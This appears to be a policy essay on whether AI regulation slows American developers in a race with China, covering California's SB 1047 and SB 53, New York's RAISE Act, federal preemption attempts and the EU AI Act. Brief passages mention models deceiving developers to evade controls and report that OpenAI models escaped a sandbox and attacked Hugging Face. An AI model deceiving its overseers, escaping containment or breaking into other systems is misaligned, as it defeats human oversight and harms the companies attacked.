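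The ban on releasing unreasonably risky models could have delayed a launch, and perhaps the audits could have too. It is hard to say how often, because regulators and courts would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who defended the bill, argued that most of its requirements amounted to having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it (Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*).

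### Who brought up the race

OpenAI made the best-known version of the national security case. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that the federal government, not the states, should regulate frontier models because of AI's importance to American competitiveness and national security. He also warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that leaving would be pointless because the bill applied to anyone doing business in the state, and pointed to former defence officials who supported it.

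In his letter, Kwon argues about which government should make the rules, and his argument is compatible with a federal law just as strict as SB 1047. Leading Silicon Valley entrepreneurs made the race argument more directly. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, they feared slower innovation and a significant advantage for other countries. The Observatory's summary links this fear to the veto, but it must mean the bill. Eight of California's representatives in Congress made a different argument, telling Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local.

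Newsom didn't mention China or any other rival in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He objected that the bill selected models by their cost and size and ignored what people used them for. He wrote that a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous, while a large one would face strict standards even for basic functions. He did worry about curtailing innovation, but as a loss to the public. He also rejected the view that California has no role in regulating the national security implications of AI, and wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

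Newsom may have had other reasons for the veto that he didn't give. The law he signed a year later uses the same 10^26 threshold and adds a revenue threshold, so it singles out large developers even more sharply than the bill he vetoed for doing so. The biggest change was in how much the law required of them.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

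A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. It must explain, among other things, how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about that risk, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

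When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, which it can include in the system card that developers usually publish anyway. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of models.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Most kinds count only if somebody has died or been hurt, or if a catastrophic risk has materialised. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

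The law forbids retaliation against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation, and large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates on the investigation. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other staff must rely on California's general whistleblower law. If a large developer breaks the rules, including those in its own framework, only the attorney general can seek a civil penalty. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in this category.

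| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to switch the model off | No requirement |
| Release | Ban on models posing unreasonable risk | Developer may release, but must publish its assessment |
| Audits | Independent auditor | None, but the framework must cover the use of outside assessors |
| Regulator | Board of Frontier Models | None, but a state department recommends new definitions |
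| Computing providers | Must check on customers | No requirement |
| Maximum fine | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 also lost provisions before it passed. Earlier drafts required audits starting in 2030, allowed fines of up to $10 million and extended whistleblower protections to contractors. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The final Assembly vote was 45 to 7.

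SB 53 never makes a company wait, which is the most important fact about the law for the drag premise. A developer needs no licence or approval, and may publish its report on the day it releases the model. The duty to follow the framework comes closest to slowing a company down. If a company's framework promises to withhold a model that crosses some danger threshold, releasing that model is now illegal. But the company wrote the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the change with a justification within 30 days. A duty to publish therefore slows a developer far less than the precautions in *Racing to the Precipice* do.

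### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act began as a tougher law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it would impose "broad compliance obligations" without being specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature had agreed to amend it, and she signed the final version on March 27, 2026.

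The amendments to New York's RAISE Act adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold. They also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). New York remains stricter than California on incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours (Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*). The act also lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services write further rules, so the burden could grow without another vote in the legislature. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, so there is no evidence yet on whether it slows developers down.

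### What compliance costs

The official estimates cover only what California would spend, not what companies would. The Department of Justice expected to need $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). That estimate dates from when the department was going to receive the incident reports, a job that legislators later gave to the Office of Emergency Services. If a company needed a team of the same size and cost to comply, $2 million a year would be 0.4% of revenue at the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share at OpenAI or Google. These figures don't measure lost time, which the race argument depends on.

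The companies' existing practices are a better clue. According to the law's findings, the major developers had voluntarily made publishing a safety framework an industry best practice. Anthropic told legislators that SB 53 would formalise what it and many of its competitors already did, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* concludes that much of it codifies practices the big companies already claim to follow. Anthropic had an interest in supporting the bill, because a rule that copies its own practices would burden it less than a competitor with worse ones. Meta was less enthusiastic but far from hostile, and told TechCrunch, in *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, that the bill was a step towards balancing guardrails with innovation.

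Anthropic also argued that competition was a reason to have a law. Without one, it wrote, developers of increasingly powerful models "could face growing incentives to dial back their own safety" programmes to compete. In this race to the bottom, each company weakens its safeguards because the others might. Here the competitors are American companies, so one law can bind them all, but it does not bind a Chinese company outside California's reach.

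Critics object to the law's paperwork and the risk to trade secrets more than to delay. The R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns of heavy compliance burdens and exposed trade secrets. The law does let companies redact trade secrets if they describe and justify the redactions. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to the quarterly summaries and to million-dollar fines for what might be clerical errors, and they asked for 60 days to correct violations. They also feared that innovation would suffer if the law didn't make clear who is responsible for a model that someone else has modified.

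Their letter argued that China's DeepSeek shows a small company can build a powerful and potentially risky model, so a law based on developers' size will miss some of the danger. That is a reason to cover more companies, or different ones, and has little to do with American companies falling behind. They came closer to the race argument when they warned that foreign adversaries might steal the confidential risk summaries from the state. If a leak helped a rival catch up, a disclosure rule could reduce a country's lead without slowing its developers.

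OpenAI's later conduct is probably the most informative evidence from a covered company. In June 2026, five months after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI proposed writing the Californian law, RAISE and a similar Illinois bill into federal law and then overriding the states' own versions, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). If SB 53 were delaying each of its releases by weeks, OpenAI would be unlikely to want the law nationwide. It might still want that to block something stricter, so the proposal shows that OpenAI can tolerate these duties, but not that they impose no burden.

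### A cheap law with gaps

Weak enforcement may be part of why the law is cheap to comply with. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Outsiders can see little of the law's first year, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to produce annual, anonymised summaries until January 2027.

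In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and tools. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* found that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, and the state agreed that it fell below the threshold. Legislators had narrowed several categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, partly to meet opponents' objections. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Wiener now thinks California should have kept to the original draft. One reason SB 53 costs little to comply with is that it requires so little of developers, even after an AI system has broken into another company.

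### Frontier models since January 2026

American developers have not visibly slowed down. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes "striking advances" in fields from mathematics to coding in the year after the law passed. It adds that risks once thought hypothetical, the word the members of Congress had used in 2024, are now documented. For example, models have discovered and exploited software flaws that nobody knew about.

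These advances show that the law did not stop development, but not how fast the models would have improved without it. The leading American developers all have to comply, so there is no similar group of exempt companies to compare them with. Other things changed in the same months, including the amount of computing power and the use of AI in AI research, and a big enough boost from these could hide a slowdown caused by the law. The companies had also adopted safety frameworks before 2026, so the earlier pace already reflects any slowdown the frameworks caused. Comparing the two periods would at best reveal any further slowdown from making them compulsory.

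A small effect would be even harder to detect. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, but the top score changes only when a stronger model comes out, so a two-week delay to every release would be easy to miss. Continued progress therefore doesn't refute a supporter of the race argument who thinks two weeks could be decisive. The text of the law is better evidence against them, since it requires no step that would take two weeks.

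None of this is strong evidence about SB 1047, which never took effect. Its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models could have caused no delay in most years, but a delay of months in a year when a model turned out to be dangerous. Some free-market groups also distinguish between the two kinds of law. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 and calls SB 1047 heavy-handed, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

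California is now considering a bill intended to slow AI development. SB 27, introduced by state senator Josh Becker in December 2026, would limit the share of computing power that developers can devote to AI research and make them wait before using a new model for that research. It could eventually cap how fast capabilities advance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses the bill and writes that it could seriously slow progress, adding "That's the point." Its supporters can't answer the race argument by citing SB 53's low costs, so they have to argue that the safeguard is worth the lost time.

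## The American attempt to block state AI laws

A company that objects to California's SB 27 has to fight it there, and may then have to fight a similar bill in New York or Colorado. Since May 2025, the White House and leading Republicans in Congress have tried to end such fights by overriding state AI laws at the federal level, often citing competition with China. Congress has so far refused, so President Trump has turned to lawsuits and threats to withhold federal money.

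### The ten-year moratorium

The first attempt was a 450-word section of the One Big Beautiful Bill, a tax and spending bill that the House passed by 215 votes to 214 on May 22, 2025. The section would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". According to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*, the ban covered existing laws as well as new ones. It defined AI broadly enough to include facial recognition and software used in hiring, housing and government benefits.

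Supporters said that a patchwork of state laws stifles innovation and hampers the United States in its competition with China, as Tuquero (2025) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The House vote is weak evidence of how many members agreed, because the bill also covered taxes and immigration, and some who voted for it later criticised its AI section.

The Senate version was much weaker. States that regulated AI would have lost access to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to Insurance Journal (2025), so a state could have kept its laws by giving up the money. Over the weekend before the vote, Ted Cruz negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, but she backed out (Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*). Blackburn then joined Maria Cantwell in an amendment to remove the section. The Senate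 adopted it 99 to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting no, a result the Senate Daily Press Gallery (2025) logged at 4:24 a.m. on July 1.

That margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz voted to remove the section once his compromise had failed. He blamed several opponents who "hated the moratorium", including China, according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*. If China did hate it, that would be some evidence for the drag premise, since Beijing would presumably be worried about faster American development. But Cruz also named Gavin Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "transgender groups", and he left out the many Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who also opposed the moratorium.

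Cantwell had told the May 2025 hearing that "we want to win against China", which Abiri cites as evidence that both parties talk about a race. After the vote, she said the result would let Congress work on a federal framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership" in AI (Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). She and Cruz both wanted the United States to win the race, but they disagreed about whether state consumer protection laws would make it lose.

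### From the defence bill to an executive order

In November 2025, David Sacks and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) cites people familiar with the talks as saying that the aim was to stop emerging regulation in New York and California. Trump backed the idea on social media, calling for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (Axios' *Trump backs ban on state AI laws* (2025)). Blackburn and other Republicans still objected. On December 2, Scalise conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision (Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025)).

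Nine days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order makes the race argument explicitly, though it never names China. It says the United States is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that, to win, its companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation".

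The order then lists three objections to state laws: they create 50 different regimes, which is hardest on start-ups; they increasingly force companies to build ideological bias into their models; and they sometimes regulate conduct in other states. Only the first has much to do with speed, and someone could accept the other two even if the United States were not in a race.

An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this one works indirectly:

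- The attorney general must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days. States on the list become ineligible, as far as federal law allows, for broadband grants that pay for anything other than building networks.
- Other agencies must consider making grants conditional on a state passing no conflicting AI law, or promising not to enforce one it already has.
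- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission must explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful outputs.
- Two White House advisers must draft a bill that preempts conflicting state laws.

The order bars the draft bill from preempting otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, on data centres (apart from general permitting reforms) or on how state governments buy and use AI. These exemptions apply only to the draft bill, and nothing in the order stops the task force from challenging a child safety law.

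State AI laws remain in force under the order unless a court or Congress blocks them. The privacy group EPIC goes further and argues that no president or agency can erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The security expert Bruce Schneier wrongly described the order as "banning state-level AI regulations" in a note added to Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*. The order can still put pressure on a state, since defending a law in court is expensive and a poor state may need the grants.

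### Colorado and Minnesota in court

Colorado's AI Act of 2024, SB24-205, is the only state law the order singles out. It would have required developers of AI used for important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and health care, to document their systems, assess the risk of bias and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to challenge the law on April 9, 2026. The federal government asked to join the case two weeks later and the court agreed, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*.

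*DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, by Cooper, Weaver and colleagues at another law firm, describes the move as the latest step by an administration that thinks state rules could impede the country's ability to win the AI race. The Justice Department's legal claim, however, is about equal protection. It alleges that the law violates this constitutional guarantee by making companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The government could therefore win the case without showing that the law had slowed any developer. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) quotes the official in charge accusing Colorado of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology".

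The law never took effect. Colorado had repealed it by July, but a new federal proposal still used it as an example, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). The replacement, SB 26-189, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, but its enforcement is suspended, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

Governor Jared Polis had expressed reservations about the original law long before xAI sued, and had called a special session in August 2025 to amend it. Legislators couldn't agree on amendments and only postponed the start date. Federal pressure may have helped bring about the repeal, but Colorado was already arguing over the law before the lawsuit.

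Minnesota's ban on "nudification" is a stranger target. The law prohibits using AI to add realistic intimate body parts to a picture of somebody, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued in July 2026 on free speech grounds, and the Justice Department filed in its support (Constantin (2026), *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On September 4, the judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and hadn't shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed.

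The free speech objection may have merit, since a broadly worded ban could cover legitimate images. But the case makes little sense as an attempt to win a technological race, because a developer can block fake intimate images in its product without slowing the training of its next model. Even Cruz has praised a federal law against such images.

### How companies used China

Mark Zuckerberg made a version of the race argument as early as 2018, when he told the Senate that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, it would "fall behind Chinese competitors". Transformer traces the argument from then to the present, drawing on *When the chips are down* (2026), a study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. It looks at who invoked the race in testimony, advertisements and policy papers, and which policy they wanted at the time.

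The race has been used to argue for very different policies. Military contractors used it to ask for a bigger Pentagon AI budget. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has used it to ask for tighter export controls on chips, while the chip maker Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world. The race became a regular argument against regulation in 2024, when the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that California's SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025, the Meta-funded American Edge Project ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race, and its chief executive said that uncoordinated state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead".

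In March 2025, OpenAI and Google objected to state rules in their comments on the White House's planned AI Action Plan. OpenAI's submission mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it in every proposal, including those on data centres and copyright. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used milder language when he testified to the Senate that May, asking for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", as Abiri records. The Action Plan, published that July, discouraged state AI regulation and began by declaring a race for global dominance.

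The companies also put money into elections. In August 2025, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a campaign group that can raise unlimited sums). It raised over $100 million to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

This history shows that companies found the argument useful and that officials now repeat it, but not that it changed anyone's mind. Trump's advisers on AI came largely from the same circle of investors and might have opposed state laws anyway. The Senate vote counts against the idea that mentioning China gets any policy through Washington, since 99 senators heard the argument and voted the other way. Transformer also has interests of its own. Its editor co-wrote the study, and Transformer discloses that its main funder also paid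 for some of the research groups that helped shape Biden's chip controls.

### Fifty rulebooks or fewer rules

The executive order's goal is a "minimally burdensome national standard". The phrase combines two claims, that 50 sets of rules cost more to comply with than one, and that the single set should be light. A federal law that required a licence for every frontier model would remove the cost of having 50 sets of rules, but it would slow developers more than all current state laws combined.

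The main proposals differ in how they treat the two claims.

| Proposal | State laws affected | Federal rule in their place |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Most AI laws, for ten years | None |
| Senate version, June 2025 | Unchanged, but states that regulate AI lose access to a fund | None |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Unchanged unless a court blocks them | Possibly a disclosure standard |
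| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 | Laws on AI development, for three years | A federal framework |

The moratorium was therefore a proposal for fewer rules, even though its supporters presented it as a way to avoid a patchwork of state laws, because it would have blocked those laws without putting federal ones in their place. This is unusual, according to Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025). They write in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a history published by the Carnegie Endowment, that when Congress has overridden state laws on a new technology, it has typically replaced them with a federal rule. They add that the Supreme Court doesn't let Congress forbid states to legislate in a field unless Congress also creates a federal scheme that regulates the private companies or people involved.

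Supporters have a precedent in airline deregulation. In 1978, Congress cut back federal regulation of airlines and barred the states from making their own rules on fares, routes and services. Without that bar, states could have restored some of the rules that Congress had just removed. But the federal government kept control of air safety, so the precedent supports preempting economic regulation more than it supports leaving safety unregulated.

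They can also draw on economic theory. Fu and Phillips-Robins explain that local government works best when it bears the full effects of its decisions. When a state regulates a national industry, people elsewhere bear much of the cost. The race makes this problem worse. If a California law caused the United States to lose its lead, all 50 states would suffer, but California's legislators answer only to Californians. This is a good reason to decide some AI questions at the federal level, even for someone who wants strict rules.

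Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders think the complaint about a patchwork "rings hollow". They argue that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs all cope with local regulation, and that the big AI companies already comply with European rules much stricter than any American state's. The history supports this argument less than they suggest, because Congress overrode state rules in several of those industries. It took control of vehicle emissions in the 1960s, after New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own rules, and let only California keep a separate standard. Food manufacturers asked for national nutrition labels when state labelling bills multiplied in the late 1980s. These industries did cope with some variation, but carmakers found they could manage no more than two standards.

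The executive order stresses start-ups because a company with ten employees doesn't benefit from the size of the biggest AI companies. State laws differ in how much they burden start-ups. The strictest state rules on frontier models, in SB 53 and New York's law, exempt small companies. Colorado's original law better supports the order's argument.

A single regulator can also become a bottleneck. Fu and Phillips-Robins point to the Food and Drug Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which make uniform national rules. Critics say both agencies slow innovation far more than safety requires. Supporters of the race argument who win a federal standard may come to prefer the patchwork of state laws it replaced.

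### Which state laws reach frontier developers

Supporters often cite the number of state AI laws. In July 2025, Reason counted nearly 100 in force and nearly 1,000 more pending. Judging by what the laws do, they are less of a drag on development than one would expect from those numbers.

Fu and Phillips-Robins cite a count by New York University's Center on Tech Policy, which found that 41 states passed 107 laws directly about AI in 2024. Twenty-two states banned AI-made child abuse material or other sexual images made without consent. Seventeen restricted AI in political advertising or required its disclosure. Sixteen set up bodies to study AI, and fifteen created programmes to fund research into its use. Some of these laws don't regulate anyone, and the research programmes might speed up AI adoption.

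Only Colorado passed broad duties for developers of AI systems used for important decisions about people. Most other states did not follow. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill, and Texas narrowed one until it mainly confirmed that existing discrimination law applies to AI. In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins concluded that the "much-feared chaos" had not happened.

Since then, California and New York have passed their laws on frontier models, but New York amended its law to bring it closer to California's, so a company that complies with one has done much of the work of complying with the other. Mills reports that Connecticut now requires employers to say in layoff notices whether AI was involved. That rule could embarrass a company that replaces staff with AI, but it doesn't affect how quickly anyone trains a model.

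A count of current laws may miss the main worry, which is future laws. Fu and Phillips-Robins themselves warn that chaos at state level remains possible. They cite an earlier version of New York's bill that would have barred the release of models posing an unreasonable risk, and bills in California and Nebraska that would require evaluations or audits. California's SB 27 would go further than any of these. One large state is enough to cause a delay, because a developer is unlikely to launch a product everywhere in the country except California. The race argument against state laws therefore depends on whether a big state passes a strict law much more than on how many laws states pass.

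Even then, Congress might not need to act in advance. In 2014, Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a bill that replaced it with a far weaker national standard. Congress could do the same to an extreme AI law. A supporter could object that Congress has since become worse at passing laws, and the failures of 2025 and 2026 lend that objection some support.

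Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argues for a moratorium on grounds that don't depend on the number of state laws. He wants a "learning period" in which governments hold off from new rules until they understand the technology better, because officials who regulate early will often guess wrong and a bad law is hard to repeal. Schneier and Sanders also start from this lack of knowledge, but they want states to try different rules and compare the results. Legislators would learn something about AI during a moratorium, but not which rules work. They would learn that from 50 state experiments, though these would place some burden on companies. The choice again depends on the drag premise. Rules mostly about deepfakes and hiring would do little to slow the US in the race, but the case for waiting is stronger if the rules could delay a frontier model.

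The Obernolte-Trahan draft comes close to a compromise on preemption. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published it on June 4, 2026, three months after the White House issued its own legislative framework. The draft would preempt state laws "related to AI development" for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026) and write existing federal programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). Fu and Phillips-Robins had suggested that separating development from use was a natural place to start, because model development is a national industry and the federal government has the expertise on weapons and security risks.

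The bipartisan draft that would preempt state laws for three years fits the race argument better than any other proposal. It is aimed at laws that could affect frontier models, much more than at laws on political advertising. But it would probably override SB 53 and New York's law, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what replaces them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports one safety group's criticism that the draft does too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Three years is also a long time in AI development, since several generations of models would appear before a state could act again.

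### Trust, and what Americans want

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, agrees that America must beat China. It opposes preempting state laws without federal standards because it thinks Americans won't use AI they don't trust, which would hurt America in the race. It reports that 83% of people in China see AI products as more beneficial than harmful, compared with 39% in the United States, and that only about 10% of American businesses had adopted AI by late 2025. It wants Congress to pass federal standards before preempting conflicting state laws.

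The order of these steps matters. If Congress preempts state laws before writing a federal standard, companies have what they want and little reason to support one. If it writes the standard first, everyone can see what the states would be giving up.

The evidence on trust is weaker than the argument about timing. China and the United States differ in many ways besides their AI rules, so the gap between 83% and 39% doesn't show that regulation would close it. In another survey that Heritage cites, 81% of people said they would be more willing to trust AI if laws governed its responsible use. But people are poor at predicting their own behaviour, and many use products they say they distrust. The trust argument also concerns the commercial race, so it has little force for someone who thinks the race is to build AGI first, which a company could do without its customers' trust.

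Heritage cites a poll in which 57% of Americans opposed adding preemption to the defence bill and 19% supported it, with opposition in every age and income group. In the same poll, 90% thought Congress should put protecting children from chatbots ahead of advancing and subsidising the AI industry. Heritage gives neither the exact wording nor the sample size. Few Americans will have had a settled view on what belongs in a defence bill, so the description they heard probably shaped their answers. The 90% result is unsurprising because people were comparing child protection with industry subsidies. Neither result shows how many Americans would accept slower AI development in return for safety rules if they thought China would get ahead, which is the trade-off at issue in the race argument.

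The polls still count against the suggestion, sometimes made by supporters of preemption, that state legislators are imposing rules on a public that wants AI developed quickly. Heritage, whose readers are mostly on the right, also warns Republicans that championing preemption is "perilous".

### After the midterms

McDaniel (2026) reported for NPR in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that by September 2026 members of Congress were more willing to regulate AI, but passing a law still looked slow. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only measure with a plausible chance of passing before the November elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs. Neither preemption nor a federal standard passed.

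Democrats then won both houses and will take control in January 2027. Blocking state laws without setting a federal standard failed in a Republican Congress and now looks close to impossible. But Trump can veto any bill the new Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, presents the change as an opening for light rules that address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation.

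Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the elections but thinks a federal standard could follow. Smith also notes that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in value in the days after the vote. Some investors evidently thought the result would cost the companies money. This is weak evidence for the drag premise, because share prices reflect expected profits, and a rule can reduce profits without slowing research. Restrictions on data centres, which the new Congress could also influence, would be more likely to reduce profits and slow research.

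Fu and Phillips-Robins find that Congress usually preempts state laws when one side wants regulation and the industry fears many state rules more than one federal rule. Both conditions are closer to being met than they were in 2025. This suggests a possible deal in which Democrats offer uniform rules and the companies, in return, accept duties they would once have opposed. The race argument will matter most in deciding how strict those duties should be, since the complaint about 50 different state rulebooks doesn't address that question.

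## The European Union's delay of its AI Act

Both sides in the American fight over state laws assumed that the United States was ahead and argued about how to stay there. European politicians make the race argument for a region that is behind. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, said in *Mario Draghi in Brussels* (Draghi, 2025) that the United States built 40 large general-purpose models in 2024, China 15 and the European Union 3. EU governments cite his 2024 report on competitiveness as a starting point for simplifying their rules.

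The premise about how long leads last changes when a country is behind. An American supporter has to believe that leads last, because otherwise extra speed gains little. A European who wants to catch up has to believe that leads aren't permanent, but if they vanish within months, Europe can wait and copy. The European version is therefore most plausible if a country that is behind can still catch up but won't be able to for much longer.

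In Europe, the security premise is about dependence, often on an ally. Draghi said that reliance on the United States for defence was one of the reasons given for accepting a trade deal "largely on American terms". Europe could face similar pressure if its hospitals and factories ran on American AI. CERRE's *Charting a European path to competitiveness* (2026) recommends building leads in new technologies so that other countries depend on Europe too.

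The AI Act also differs from the unilateral rules in the race models because it binds anyone who sells AI in the EU. OpenAI has to obey it there just as the French developer Mistral does, so loosening it helps both. A European who makes the race argument must therefore also claim either that the Act hurts European developers more than foreign ones, or that it keeps European businesses from using AI as quickly as their competitors abroad.

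### From the Draghi report to the omnibus

Draghi's report for the European Commission, *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), counts around 100 EU laws focused on technology and over 270 regulators active in digital networks. Draghi argues that only larger companies, often from outside the EU, can afford to comply with so many rules. His example from the AI Act is the extra duties on general-purpose models trained with computing power above a set threshold. That threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's.

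Most of Draghi's explanation for Europe's lag concerns problems other than the AI Act. American companies receive 61% of the world's funding for AI start-ups, Chinese companies 17% and EU companies 6%. European industry pays two to three times the American price for electricity. National rules still divide the EU's market, so a start-up that wants to grow often does better to move. Of the 147 start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of over $1 billion, 40 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. ITIF's *Draghi’s Competitiveness Report Shows Why the EU Needs a Pro-Innovation Approach* (2024) nevertheless used the report, within weeks of its publication, to argue for more flexible AI rules.

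US Vice President JD Vance made the American version of the argument in Europe in February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. He warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry" and said that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". He also said that the United States led in AI and planned to keep its lead. He was asking Europe to loosen rules that American companies have to obey there, so the United States stood to gain.

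About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the summit's declaration in favour of open, inclusive and safe AI, but the United States and Britain did not. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal sufficiently with national security. The declaration was not binding and would not have slowed any developer, so the premise that regulation slows developers cannot explain either country's refusal.

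European leaders responded mostly with funding. In Paris, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI. In April, the Commission launched the AI Continent Action Plan, which covered computing centres, data, skills and help for companies adopting AI. In September, Draghi pointed to plans for at least five "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 advanced chips. There was also some deregulation. In the week of the summit, the Commission dropped a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI, saying it saw no prospect of agreement.

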